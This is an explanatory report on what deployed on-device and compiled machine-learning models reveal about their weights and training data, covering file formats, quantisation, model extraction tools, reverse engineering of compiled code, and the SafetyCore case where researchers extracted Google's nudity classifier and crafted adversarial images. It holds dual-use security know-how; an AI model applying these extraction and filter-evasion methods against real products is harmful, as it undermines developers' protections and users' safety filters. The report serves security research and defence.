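# What Compiled and Converted Machine-Learning Models Reveal About Their Weights and Training Data

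## What happens to a model between training and deployment?

A trained neural network is a set of numbers and a description of the calculation that uses them. Training finds the numbers, usually on powerful machines and inside a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. The phones, cameras and cars that later run the network rarely receive it in that form. Developers export it from the framework, simplify it, often store its numbers at lower precision, and either pack the result into a data file or compile it into a program. Anyone who owns the device or downloads the app has a copy. That person's ability to recover the original network and its training data depends first on what these steps discard.

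The practice is common. Google's *Build once, run everywhere* reports that more than 250,000 applications use LiteRT, the company's software for running models on devices. *ExecuTorch* (Nachin, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's framework of the same name handles billions of daily inferences (runs of a trained network on new input) across the company's apps. Both figures come from the companies themselves.

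### A small network to follow

Take a network that receives two sensor readings and returns one score. It consists of five operators, each a single mathematical step:

1. A fully connected operator multiplies the readings by a 2×2 table of weights, with −0.40 and 0.875 in the first row and 1.046 and −0.472 in the second. This gives two values.
2. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each value, divides by a spread, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. For the first value these four numbers are 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 0.1; for the second, −0.4, 2, 1 and 0.
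3. ReLU replaces negative values with zero.
4. Dropout sets some values to zero at random during training, which makes the network less dependent on any one of them. At inference it does nothing.
5. A second fully connected operator multiplies the two values by 2 and 1, adds them up and adds a bias of −0.3.

For the readings (1, 1), the values after batch normalisation are 0.45 and 0.487, and the score is 1.087.

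The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produced. The architecture is everything else in the list: the operators, their settings, and how they connect. Wu, Zou and colleagues describe it in *NEUROSCOPE* as a directed computation graph. Each node is an operator, and the data passed between nodes are tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. The graph here is a simple chain, but real networks branch and rejoin, and hold millions or billions of weights.

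### From program to graph

In the training framework, the network is a program, usually written in Python, and export turns it into a graph. PyTorch's exporter traces the code and records the operators it calls. Nachin and colleagues describe the result as containing only operators from a defined set and the shapes of the tensors, with no Python semantics. A further pass reduces the number of distinct operators. PyTorch's tensor library has thousands, according to PyTorch's *Architecture and Components*, but ExecuTorch rewrites the graph with fewer than 300. A layer that the developer wrote as one unit can therefore become several smaller operators.

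A model can run without the names its developer chose. Instructions in an ExecuTorch file refer to tensors by their index in a list, and the small network would return 1.087 whatever its first layer was called in the source code. But export alone does not erase the names. The exported graph does not group operators into layers, but PyTorch keeps the grouping and the source code as metadata. Whether any of this metadata reaches the user depends on later tools.

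A deployed model normally leaves out what only training needs. For example, a training algorithm often keeps extra numbers for every weight, such as a running average of its recent changes. These numbers are called the optimiser state, and inference doesn't use them. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for AI on mobile devices, lists the contents of a shipped model as its structure, weights, operators, input and output specifications, and extras such as labels or vocabularies. It doesn't list optimiser state. An exception is training on the device, which ExecuTorch supports and which requires shipping the backward half of the calculation too.

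### Rewriting the graph

The exported graph still contains work that inference can skip. Dropout is the clearest example, and ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's program for running models in the ONNX format, deletes it as a redundant node. Constant folding removes more work by computing in advance any part of the graph that depends only on stored numbers. In batch normalisation, this includes dividing the learned scale by the spread, which gives 1/0.5 = 2 for the first value and 1/2 = 0.5 for the second.

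The batch normalisation can then vanish altogether, because doubling a value gives the same result as doubling the row of weights that produced it. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, write the new weight and bias as

w′ = γw / √(σ² + ε)

b′ = β − γμ / √(σ² + ε)

where γ is the learned scale, β the offset, μ the mean, and the square root is the spread (ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero). The first row of the small network becomes −0.80 and 1.75, with a bias of 0.1 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.5. The second becomes 0.523 and −0.236, with a bias of 0.2. The readings (1, 1) still give 1.087. The tool that AMD's *ONNX Model Passes* documents makes the same change and removes the batch-normalisation node from the graph.

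Someone who finds −0.80 in the folded weights cannot tell whether training produced −0.40 with a factor of 2 or −0.20 with a factor of 4. Folding also merges the mean and the spread, which training computed as averages over batches of its data, into the weights and biases. The folded network still computes the same function, and the ratios between weights in a row survive because one factor multiplies the whole row.

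Operator fusion merges neighbouring operators into one function, so the program doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. *TVM* (Chen, Moreau and colleagues, 2018), which describes a compiler for neural networks, sets out general rules for fusion. Element-by-element operators such as addition can merge with one another. A sum can absorb the element-by-element operators that feed it, and a convolution (the operator that slides a small grid of weights over an image) can absorb those that follow it. Sorting cannot fuse with anything. In the paper's tests on a graphics card, fusion made the affected workloads 1.2 to 2 times as fast. In the small network, ReLU merges into the first fully connected operator, and five operators have become two functions. This removes the boundary between the layer and its ReLU, but the code must still replace negative values with zero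 somewhere.

Changing the memory layout changes only the order in which the numbers are stored. The folded weights are −0.80, 1.75, 0.523, −0.236 when stored row by row, and −0.80, 0.523, 1.75, −0.236 when stored column by column. The order is often more complicated, to suit the chip. Chen and colleagues give the example of an accelerator that multiplies 4×4 blocks and so needs its data cut into 4×4 tiles. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) found that compilers rearrange convolution weights so that an ordinary processor can load four or eight of them at once. No information is lost, but an observer who guesses the wrong order will assign weights to the wrong positions.

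ONNX Runtime can apply these rewrites in advance and save the rewritten graph, or apply them each time the app starts. If it applies them at start-up, the file on the device may still contain the batch normalisation with all its numbers. Developers choose between the two based on start-up time, but the choice also determines how much training-time structure they ship.

### Quantisation

Training commonly keeps each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. Quantisation replaces it with a small integer, often of 8 bits, which cuts storage to a quarter. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, describe the scheme that TensorFlow Lite adopted. It needs two further numbers for each array of weights. The scale s is the size of the step between neighbouring values that the integers can represent. The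 zero-point z is the integer that stands for exactly zero. Storing a weight w means computing

q = round(w/s) + z

and the approximate weight comes back as

w ≈ s(q − z).

Eight bits allow the integers 0 to 255. Anything that would fall outside is clipped to the nearer end.

The simplest choice for weights is to let the integers span the range from the smallest weight to the largest. The folded weights run from −0.80 to 1.75. Dividing this range of 2.55 into 255 steps gives s = 0.01, and zero maps to z = 80.

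| Weight w | w/s | Stored integer q | Recovered s(q − z) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −80 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 1.75 | 175 | 255 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 0.523 | 52.3 | 132 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| −0.236 | −23.6 | 56 | −0.24 | 0.004 |

Rounding moves w/s by at most one half, so it moves the weight by at most s/2, here 0.005. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) formally proves this bound. The bound does not cover clipped values. With the same scale, a weight of 2.10 would become 1.75, an error 70 times the maximum from rounding. Quantising only these four weights changes the output for the readings (1, 1) from 1.087 to 1.08.

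The lost digits cannot be recovered, but the scale and zero-point must accompany the integers in some form, because the arithmetic is wrong without them. An observer who reads all three therefore obtains the weights the device uses, though not the developer's more precise version. Compiled integer arithmetic can make this a little harder. Jacob and colleagues show that the scales of a layer's weights, inputs and outputs can be merged into a single multiplier computed beforehand, so the code no longer needs each scale separately.

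Precision also varies within a model. One extreme weight stretches the scale for its whole array and makes the other weights less precise, so some tools give each output channel its own scale. Biases usually stay at 32 bits because an error in a bias shifts many outputs in the same direction. If a tool also quantises the values passed between operators, it needs their typical range. Jacob and colleagues measure that range as training data passes through the network, so the stored scales contain a very coarse summary of that data.

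### Two ways to ship the result

The first option is a converted model file, which holds the graph and the weights as data. The app adds an inference runtime, also called an interpreter, that reads the file and executes its operators. LiteRT works this way. Wang, Parikh and colleagues (2026) present it in *LiteRT* as the successor to TensorFlow Lite, and according to Google, its .tflite files can come from PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. The runtime contains one general implementation of each type of operator, so a network with several convolutions calls the same function each time with different settings and weights, as Wu and colleagues note. The small network would become a file with two fully connected operators and nine numbers. Because the same program code could run any other network, an observer can learn a great deal from the file but little from the code.

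The alternative is a compiled model, which is machine code that a deep-learning compiler such as TVM or Facebook's Glow generates for one particular network. The compiler typically turns each operator, or each fused group of operators, into its own function, so two convolutions with different settings become two functions. The small network becomes two functions, some code that calls them in order, and the same nine numbers somewhere in the program's data. The first function may have no label identifying it as "fully connected", but its pattern of multiplications and additions still reflects that. The pattern varies by compiler. Liu and colleagues compared the code that three compilers generated for the same convolution and found very different structures. The underlying mathematics has to stay the same, though, and methods for reading compiled models rely on that.

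Some products do not fit neatly into either category, compiled or converted. TVM's standard output in the design of Chen and colleagues is a module containing the optimised graph, the generated operators and the parameters, although TVM can also produce a standalone executable. An ExecuTorch file holds a list of instructions, some of which call general-purpose operators while others pass a whole piece of the graph to code compiled for a particular chip. Product names are not a reliable guide either. LiteRT's current programming interface is called CompiledModel, but it loads an ordinary .tflite file.

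### What can leak, and to whom

An outsider may want the architecture, the weights or the training data. Wu and colleagues note that architectures take considerable human effort and computing power to develop, that companies treat them as intellectual property, and that knowing a model's architecture makes several other attacks easier. Someone who has both the architecture and the weights has a working copy of the model. Both must be on the device in some form for it to run the network.

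Inference needs the weights but not the training records, and none of the steps above copies those records into the product. Training adjusted the weights to fit the records, and an outsider can learn about the records only from the effects of that adjustment. The usual test is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set.

What an outsider can learn also depends on their access to the model. A person who has the file can study it without running it, which is called static analysis. A person who can run the model under their own control can also inspect the program's memory, where inputs, outputs and weights appear as the operators execute. The owner of a phone can often do both. Accelerators limit what can be observed in this way, and Wu and colleagues could see only the inputs and outputs of the part of a graph that ran on such a chip. Someone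 who can only observe the hardware must rely on side effects, such as timing or patterns of memory access, and Liu and colleagues observe that these attacks have mainly recovered architectures. Huang and colleagues group memory and hardware side channels under a single "execution-level" attacker, but this report treats them separately because a copy of memory, unlike a timing measurement, can contain the weights themselves.

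To copy a model that runs on someone else's server, an attacker sends inputs, collects the outputs, and trains a new network on the pairs. Liu and colleagues note that this is difficult because the attacker needs many suitable inputs, which are hard to get for something like medical images, as well as enough computing power to train the copy and, usually, prior knowledge of the architecture. Even a good copy only imitates the original's answers with weights of its own. Someone who has the shipped model already has the original's weights, though they may be folded, rounded and rearranged, and has to work out how to read them.

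## What can be read directly from a converted model file?

A converted model file contains nearly everything an outsider would want to know about the network, because the general-purpose runtime has no other source for that information. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) notes that the file can only use layers from a limited standard set, and that most of the programs that execute those layers are open source. An outsider therefore starts with working code that can read the format.

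### Reading a LiteRT file

A LiteRT file is easy to find among an app's other files because the characters TFL3, which mark the format, follow its first four bytes. The rest of the file uses FlatBuffers, a general-purpose format for structured data, and a reader needs a schema (a list of the fields and their types) to interpret it. Google publishes the schema, and *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) notes that anyone can use it to convert a .tflite file to JSON, a text format that gives each field by name.

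Take the small network with two sensor readings, after folding and 8-bit quantisation. The JSON for its first layer would contain:

- a tensor with a name, the shape 2×2, an 8-bit type, the scale 0.01 and the zero-point 80
- a buffer with the four stored integers 0, 255, 132 and 56
- an operator of the type "fully connected", with the numbers of the tensors it reads and writes
- a setting of that operator called the fused activation, with the value "ReLU".

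These entries are enough to recover the rounded weights. The ReLU still appears by name, even though fusion merged it into the layer. Dropout and batch normalisation have no entries.

Tensor names are free text, and converters often copy them from the training framework, so a layer name that a developer chose may still be in the file on a user's phone. A file may also contain a list of labels, which reveals the model's task, or the vocabulary of a tokeniser (rules for splitting text into units), which can give clues about the training data.

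Without labels, the file describes a calculation but not what it is for. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason an extracted model may be of no immediate use. An attacker has to know, for example, that the input is a photograph of a bird and that output number 7 stands for a species, and that information may exist only in the app's code. Tools such as TIM, described by Huang and colleagues, can recover some of it. TIM traces the parts of an Android app that prepare the model's input and interpret its output, and rebuilds them as runnable code.

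All of this assumes the developer shipped the file as the converter wrote it. Encryption hides the signature and the structure until the app decrypts the model.

### How the formats differ

The common formats differ more in packaging than in what they give away.

| Format | What identifies the file | What it stores in the clear |
|---|---|---|
| LiteRT (.tflite) | TFL3 after the first four bytes | Operators and their settings; tensor names and shapes; weights with scales and zero-points; sometimes labels |
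| ONNX (.onnx) | A graph packed in Protobuf, a format similar to FlatBuffers; strings that begin with "onnx::" | Operators and their settings; tensor names and shapes; weights |
| Core ML (.mlmodel) | The file suffix | Structure and operators; weights; input and output specifications; sometimes labels or vocabularies |
| ExecuTorch (.pte) | ET and two digits, then eh and two digits | A list of instructions; tensor shapes; weights; parts compiled for a chip appear as blocks of bytes |
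| GGUF (.gguf) | GGUF as the first four bytes | The name of the architecture and its dimensions; the tokeniser's vocabulary; tensor names and shapes; weights |

The signatures for LiteRT, ONNX and ExecuTorch come from a list that Guyomard and colleagues compiled for finding models inside software packages.

Unlike the other formats, GGUF, which the llama.cpp runtime for language models uses, stores no computation graph. The file identifies the model's family, such as Llama, and gives the number of layers and their sizes. The code that builds the graph for that family is in llama.cpp, which is open source, so an outsider can still work out the graph.

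An ExecuTorch file can reveal less than the other four, because the parts compiled for an accelerator contain no readable list of operators. The amount hidden varies by app, since each developer decides how much of the graph to delegate to the accelerator.

### What conversion takes away

Conversion to LiteRT removes the ability to compute gradients, which measure how much a result changes when one of the numbers behind it changes slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to improve the network. An attacker can use the gradient with respect to the input to find an adversarial example, a picture with a tiny alteration that changes the network's answer. Training frameworks can compute gradients, but LiteRT only runs the network forwards, from input to output. According to Zhou and colleagues, it offers no function for gradients or for the values between layers.

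The file still contains everything that the missing calculation needs. For the readings (1, 1), both values in the small network are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and the gradient is simple arithmetic on the weights:

- for the first reading, 2 × (−0.80) + 0.523 = −1.077
- for the second reading, 2 × 1.75 − 0.236 = 3.264.

Raising the second reading by 0.1 therefore raises the score by about 0.33. The rounded weights from the quantised file give gradients of −1.08 and 3.26, which are close enough to those from the unrounded weights for any attack.

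Doing this for a network with millions of weights requires software, so the attacker has to move the model back into a training framework. Until recently that was hard, so researchers who attacked phone models usually worked on a surrogate, either a similar public model or an imitation trained on the target's outputs, and hoped that the adversarial examples would also fool the original.

Zhou and colleagues collected 173,905 Google Play apps from 2021 and 2022, found TensorFlow Lite code in 674 of them and extracted 244 models. They first tried existing converters, going from TensorFlow Lite through ONNX to PyTorch, which worked for 16 models. They then built REOM, a tool that repairs the intermediate ONNX version, and it converted 226 of the 244 (92.6%).

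Most of the repairs undo changes the LiteRT converter made. When a quantised model becomes an ONNX graph, for instance, each set of 8-bit weights gains an extra operator that turns the integers back into decimals, and the PyTorch converter fails on this side branch. REOM does the calculation once, stores the decimals as ordinary weights and deletes the operator. It also replaces operators that have no PyTorch counterpart with combinations of simpler ones. For example, the operator that quantises a value becomes a division, an addition and a step that clips the result to between 0 and 255.

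Operators that a developer wrote, or that the framework has since dropped, are harder to convert. REOM looks for a standard operator with a similar name, substitutes it, and runs 100 random inputs through both the original and the altered model. It accepts the replacement if the outputs differ by no more than 0.1. This worked for 6 of the 24 models with such operators, and the other 18 were the only models in the study that failed to convert. All 24 would have converted with a far looser threshold, but the results might no longer behave like the originals.

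For most of the models that did convert, the average difference in output between the copy and the original was below 0.001 of the output's range. On nine image classifiers with public test pictures, the copy's accuracy was within 1.36 percentage points of the original's. The largest gap was in a cassava disease model, where accuracy fell from 93.12% to 91.76%. Zhou and colleagues report that attacks using the copies succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% using surrogates, and that the alterations to the pictures were a hundred times smaller.

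The 92.6% is a share of the models that the team had already extracted, all in one format and from apps that are now four or five years old. Results for other formats depend on whether somebody has written a converter. In 2025, Guyomard and colleagues found one for ONNX but none for ExecuTorch, which they attribute mainly to the format being new. PyTorch's older TorchScript format needs no conversion, because PyTorch can compute gradients for it directly.

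### The SafetyCore case

The same researchers applied all of these steps to SafetyCore, a widely installed Android system service that Google introduced in November 2024. Other apps give it an image, and a model on the phone classifies whether the content is sensitive. At the time of the study, the only app using the service was Google Messages, which blurs pictures in which the model detects nudity and shows a warning. This design is good for privacy because the pictures stay on the phone, but it also gives every user a copy of the model.

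Guyomard and colleagues, of the French company Skyld AI, examined the service on a Pixel 6 with Android 15. Without running anything, they searched the files that SafetyCore had downloaded and found the model by the characters TFL3. The model was not encrypted, and its weights were 8-bit integers, which REOM converted to decimals to produce a PyTorch version. The researchers saw no significant difference in behaviour between the original and the PyTorch version, but they give no figures.

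They then had to work out what the model's inputs and outputs meant. The input was an array of 224×224×3 values, which fits a colour image. The graph had residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are typical of a family of image classifiers called ResNet. The model ended with a sigmoid, a function that maps each value into the range from 0 to 1, and had four outputs. A sigmoid treats each output separately, so the four values were probably separate yes-or-no labels for the same image. Test images supported this, as explicit ones raised some of the outputs above 0.5 and harmless ones left all four below it.

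Knowing the task, the researchers could guess the loss function, the measure of error that training had minimised. A gradient-based attack needs a loss function as its target. They altered three harmless pictures slightly until the extracted model classed them as explicit, then sent them to an Android phone, where Google Messages blurred all three. This is better evidence than comparing outputs on a computer, because the actual product made the same errors as the extracted model.

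The opposite error, an explicit picture that passes unblurred, matters more for safety. According to the paper, the method is the same, but the authors show no example for ethical reasons. Three pictures are also too few to establish a success rate. They were exactly the size the model expects, and the authors note that JPEG compression would have removed part of the alteration, so pictures that are resized or compressed may well behave differently. However, all Android devices share the same model, so an attacker who has worked on one phone doesn't have to start again for the next.

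The researchers also tried to recover information about the training data with a model inversion attack. In this kind of attack, the attacker searches for an input that the model scores as typical of a class, hoping that it will resemble the training examples. The attack failed, and the researchers suggest that the pictures in each class were too varied to have a common appearance and that the classes shared too many features. One failed attempt with one method is weak evidence about what other methods could find, but in this case the weights were much easier to obtain than any information about the training pictures.

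### How many apps leave their models open

Several teams have counted unprotected models across app stores. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021) analysed 46,753 popular apps from US and Chinese markets. They found 1,468 that used machine learning, and 41% of those did nothing to protect their models, so an attacker could take the files straight out of the app package.

The largest count since then used the same team's detection tool, ModelXray, which looks for the file suffixes and keywords of known frameworks. Nayan and colleagues ran it on about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 to 2023 and obtained about 16,500 models. About 3,000 remained after they removed identical copies. ModelXray could extract 48.81% of all the models in readable form, but only 33.83% of the distinct ones.

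The two percentages differ because the readable models had more copies on average than the protected ones. On the rounded totals, about 8,000 readable files were copies of about 1,000 distinct models, or eight copies each, while the protected models averaged about four. Developers thus seem to leave widely shared models open more often than rare ones. Some of the shared files are probably stock models that their owners never meant to hide. If so, the lower percentage, which is still one distinct model in three, is the better guide to how often a company exposes its own work.

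Nayan and colleagues also found that the readable share rose over the four years, even though more defences had become available. These figures can't be compared with the 41% to show a longer trend, because Sun and colleagues counted apps, while Nayan and colleagues counted models.

Both surveys miss some models. A tool that searches for known frameworks misses models in unfamiliar formats, and Nayan and colleagues report that new frameworks were becoming more popular relative to TensorFlow and PyTorch. A search of app packages also misses any model that arrives after installation, as SafetyCore's did. Apple's platform has received less attention, although Huang and colleagues cite one team that extracted Core ML models from iOS apps by looking for file suffixes. The most recent large count ends in 2023, so we don't know how common open models are in the apps of 2025 and 2026.

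### TensorRT engines

Some deployed files fall between a readable graph and machine code. TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running networks on its graphics processors, builds a file called an engine. According to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, an engine contains the model's graph and compiled functions for the graphics processor. The format is closed, so there is no public schema for extracting a list of operators and weights from the file. Under certain settings, though, NVIDIA's programming interface provides part of that list.

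This happens when the developer makes the engine refittable, which means that a program can later replace its weights without rebuilding the engine. The developer has to choose this option at build time. Before replacing weights, a program must look up which ones exist, and NVIDIA's *nvinfer1::IRefitter Class Reference* documents the functions for this. One returns the names of all replaceable weights, and another returns the data type and number of elements for any name on that list.

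NVIDIA's *Refitting an Engine* explains that weights from an ONNX file keep their original names. Otherwise, TensorRT builds a name from the layer and the weights' role in it. From these names, an outsider can learn that an engine has, for instance, a convolution with a kernel and a bias, and often where that convolution belongs in the original model.

The element counts narrow down the dimensions. NVIDIA's documentation gives the example of a convolution with 3 input channels, 64 output channels and a 3×3 kernel, which has 64 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 weights. The interface would report only the total. But if the bias has 64 elements and the input is a colour image with three channels, there are 1,728 / (64 × 3) = 9 weights for each pair of input and output channels, so the kernel is almost certainly 3×3.

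When TensorRT's optimiser has combined several sets of weights, a program that replaces one set must also supply the others, and another function returns their names. An observer can therefore find out which weights TensorRT has combined by supplying one set at a time.

The refitting interface reveals much of the architecture but none of the trained weight values. Its description of each set of weights leaves the field for values empty, and a request for the weights themselves returns only what the program has supplied. An ordinary refittable engine still contains the trained values, but an attacker has to find them in the file or in memory.

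Refitting also preserves structure that optimisation would normally erase. TensorRT can fuse a convolution with the GELU activation function that follows it, folding GELU's constants into a single compiled function. If the developer marks every weight as replaceable, these constants must stay separate and the fusion fails. NVIDIA describes this as a loss of speed and offers an option to mark only selected weights, which also shortens the list that an outsider can retrieve. Developers who convert models from PyTorch may leave another trace. PyTorch's *Weight Refit* describes a map, saved alongside the engine, between the engine's weights and the original program's parameters.

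A weight-stripped engine omits most of the trained weights. TensorRT removes those that can be supplied later without slowing the engine down and keeps the few that its optimisations depend on. NVIDIA's *Maximum Performance and Minimum Footprint for AI Apps* reports that stripping shrank the engine for a 16-bit version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights from 12,856 to 4 megabytes, and the engine for the largest part of the image generator SDXL from 6,493 to 58 megabytes. Someone who obtained only the stripped file would have the graph, the compiled functions, and the names and sizes of the missing weights, but very few of the trained weights themselves.

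A stripped engine's weights are usually stored nearby. NVIDIA designed stripping to save space. An app that supports many graphics cards needs a separate engine for each, and without stripping every engine would repeat the same weights. Stripped engines share one copy, normally the original ONNX file, and the app loads the weights into the right engine when it first starts. When ONNX Runtime manages the process, the file it produces contains the name of the ONNX model that holds the weights. The user's computer then has both the nearly empty engine and a complete, readable description of the network. The app can also save the refilled engine as a full one, so that it doesn't have to refill it at the next start.

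A developer could encrypt the ONNX file, but the full engine would remain as a second copy. NVIDIA's *Cybersecurity Disclosures* for TensorRT-RTX, a related product, warn that an attacker may be able to reverse-engineer the original model from an engine file even if the developer encrypted the original. NVIDIA doesn't say how, or how much of the model an attacker could recover. Without the ONNX file, an attacker would have to match the stored numbers to operators that exist only as compiled code.

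## Which patterns in compiled code reveal the network?

A compiled model has no list of operators, and its machine code is hard to read. In *DnD*, Wu, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran convolutions through Hex-Rays, a commercial decompiler that turns machine code into C, and got long loop bodies full of bit operations.

They nevertheless describe network code as more regular than ordinary programs. It consists mostly of nested loops, makes no calls to the operating system, and never jumps to an address it computes while running. Liu and colleagues add that even heavily optimised networks contain no overlapping instructions and no data mixed in with code, both of which make some programs hard to disassemble.

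The bigger advantage is that a function in a compiled network usually computes one of a limited set of published formulas. The 37 widely used models that Wu, Kim and colleagues collected use only 70 different operators between them. An analyst still has to find out which formula a function computes, and with what dimensions and weights. In an ordinary program, a function may calculate anything, and the analyst has to guess the programmer's intent without the names and types that compilation erased.

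*Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists four characteristics of compiled code that reveal the network. Each operator has its own function, the code rarely branches on its input, the arithmetic is floating-point, and nested loops repeat one formula for every output value.

### A small convolution

Take a convolution with a 3×3 input, a 2×2 kernel (the grid of weights) and a 2×2 output. The kernel fits over the input in four positions. In each position, the operator multiplies the four weights by the four inputs beneath them and adds up the products. If memory holds each grid row by row, the input occupies places 0 to 8, and the kernel and the output places 0 to 3 each. TVM's loop for this operator, slightly simplified, is:

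```
1  conv(input, weight, output):
2    for row in 0, 1:
3      for col in 0, 1:
4        output[2*row + col] = 0
5        for i in 0, 1:
6          for j in 0, 1:
7            output[2*row + col] +=
8              input[3*(row+i) + col+j] * weight[2*i + j]
```

The machine code keeps none of these names. It keeps three addresses, four counters, and the multiplications and additions.

### One function per operator

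Line 1 corresponds to a separate function in the compiled program. Its three arguments are the addresses of the buffers (reserved stretches of memory) for the input, the weights and the output. The function's boundaries show where the operator begins and ends.

The addresses passed to each function show how the operators connect. If the next function's input address is the same as the convolution's output address, the two operators are connected. Another function calls all the operators in turn, which gives their order.

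Published accounts differ on the order of arguments in Glow's code. Zhong and colleagues list input, weights and output, while a table by Liu and colleagues puts the output first. The decompiled Glow code printed in *DnD* writes its results through the first address, which supports the table's order. An analyst can settle the question by running the function and seeing which buffer it writes to.

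Operator fusion makes this pattern less clear by combining several operators into one function. The MobileNet that Zhong and colleagues compiled with TVM has 155 operators but only 55 operator functions. Under the usual fusion rules of TVM and Glow, though, a function contains at most one complex operator, such as a convolution. If TVM fuses a bias addition into the convolution, the function takes a fourth address, for the biases.

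Glow sometimes saves memory by letting an operator overwrite its input, so one address serves as both input and output. Compilers also add functions that were not in the developer's network, to manage memory or rearrange data.

### The checks at the start of TVM's functions

TVM's functions begin by checking their arguments. They compare the number, types and shapes of the arguments with constants fixed at compilation, and jump elsewhere if something doesn't match. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, print the checks from a function that changes the layout of a tensor. Converted from hexadecimal, the constants are:

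| Constants in the code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2 | The function takes two arguments |
| 1, 32, 2 (once for each argument) | Both hold 32-bit floating-point numbers |
| 1, 28, 28, 28, 4 | Shape of the first argument, the input |
| 1, 112, 28, 28 | Shape of the second argument, the output |

The compiler had split the channels into 28 groups of four to suit the processor, and the function joins them back into 112 ungrouped channels.

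The checks mainly reveal dimensions, and sometimes the operator type. A function that takes a tensor of shape 1×1000×1×1 and returns one of shape 1×1000 can only be flattening it. But a ReLU and a square root both return the shape they received, so for operators like these the checks only narrow the list of candidates. The checks also reveal data types, and integer weights show that the developer quantised the model.

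For the small convolution, the shapes would be 1×1×3×3, 1×1×2×2 and 1×1×2×2. These shapes don't determine every attribute. The 2×2 output could come from a kernel that moves one place at a time over the unpadded input, or from one that moves two places at a time over an input with a border of zeros. The addresses in the loop distinguish the two cases.

Rearranging the memory layout blurs several other patterns, but the constants in these checks describe the rearranged shape, so Li and colleagues use them to put weights back into their standard order. Fusion hides some shapes, because a value passed between two fused operators is no longer an argument and has no check. The loss is usually small, because an element-by-element operator doesn't change the shape of its input. Li and colleagues found the checks in both old and recent versions of TVM. They read shapes this way only from TVM's code,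 so for Glow the dimensions have to come from the loops and buffers.

### One input runs all the code

An ordinary program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion possible paths, and a single run shows one of them. The small convolution has only one path because its loops always run the same number of times, whatever numbers the input contains.

ReLU chooses between a value and zero, and max pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. Compilers implement these choices with instructions such as MAXPS, which returns the larger of two numbers without a branch. Any input in the right format therefore runs the code of almost every operator, and Liu and colleagues note that even a meaningless image will do. An analyst can thus trust what a single run shows about operator types, dimensions, connections and weights, although the lack of branches doesn't reveal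 any one of these by itself.

Code for a padded convolution may contain branches, but they depend on the position in the loop. If the small input had a border of zeros, the padded grid would have rows 0 to 4, and the code would have to test whether the current row was 0 or 4. Wu, Kim and colleagues use such tests to find the width of the padding. A compiler can avoid the tests by first copying the input into a larger array of zeros, as Glow sometimes does. The padding then appears as a separate operator.

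The exceptions include operators that sort or search, which Wu, Kim and colleagues could not capture. Some object detectors use these operators to discard overlapping boxes. Language models have a different gap because they look up each word in a table of weights. One short sentence can run all the lookup code but read only a few rows of the table.

### Floating-point arithmetic

Line 8 becomes a floating-point multiplication and an addition. The kind of arithmetic and how the steps combine point to the operator type. Sums of products suggest a convolution or a fully connected operator, and a maximum with zero suggests a ReLU.

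A common way to disguise arithmetic is to replace it with an equivalent mixture of arithmetic and bit operations. For integers, x + y equals (x XOR y) + 2(x AND y), so 5 + 3 can become 6 + 2 × 1. Zhong and colleagues point out that such identities hold only for integers. In an unquantised network, they can disguise how the program calculates memory addresses but not how it calculates the output, and the real addresses are visible anyway when the program runs. In a quantised network, the main arithmetic also uses integers, so these identities could disguise it too.

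Vectorisation, where one instruction processes several numbers at once, also makes the code harder to follow. It is the main reason Hex-Rays produces such long loop bodies.

Counting arithmetic operations isn't enough to identify an operator. Li and colleagues measured the proportions of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions in the decompiled functions, and the results for different operator types overlapped heavily. The values an operator uses and their sources can be more informative. For example, adding a bias and adding the outputs of two layers produce nearly the same code, but a bias comes from the stored weights and a layer's output comes from another function.

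### One formula for every output

The first pass through lines 4 to 8 computes one complete output value:

output[0] = input[0] × weight[0] + input[1] × weight[1] + input[3] × weight[2] + input[4] × weight[3]

The other three outputs use the same formula with the input positions shifted. For example, the next output uses inputs 1, 2, 4 and 5. An analyst who works out one output therefore understands most of the operator.

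The formula also reveals dimensions. It uses inputs 0 and 1, then skips to 3, so the kernel is two wide and each row of the input is three wide. The four loops give the same information, since each runs twice.

Loop counts also help distinguish operators whose formulas look alike. Convolutions and fully connected operators both compute sums of products, but Wu, Kim and colleagues observe that a fully connected operator needs only two loops, whereas a convolution needs at least four.

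Optimisation can upset that count. This is the same convolution after the compiler has unrolled the innermost loop (written out its passes one after the other) and fused a ReLU into the function:

```
for row in 0, 1:
  for col in 0, 1:
    output[2*row + col] = 0
    for i in 0, 1:
      output[2*row + col] += input[3*(row+i) + col] * weight[2*i]
      output[2*row + col] += input[3*(row+i) + col+1] * weight[2*i + 1]
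    output[2*row + col] = max(output[2*row + col], 0)
```

Only three loops remain, but the two long lines differ only by a step of one in each position, so an analyst can tell they used to be a loop. The formula for each output is the same as before, with a maximum around it. Liu and colleagues compared the formulas for a convolution in code from Glow, unoptimised TVM and optimised TVM, and found them mostly the same even though the machine code was very different.

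The order of the loops also matters. If the loops over the kernel were on the outside, each pass would add one product to each of the four outputs, and no output would be complete until the last pass. Zhong and colleagues use this loop order as part of a defence. It slows an analyst down, but the complete formula is still there after the last pass.

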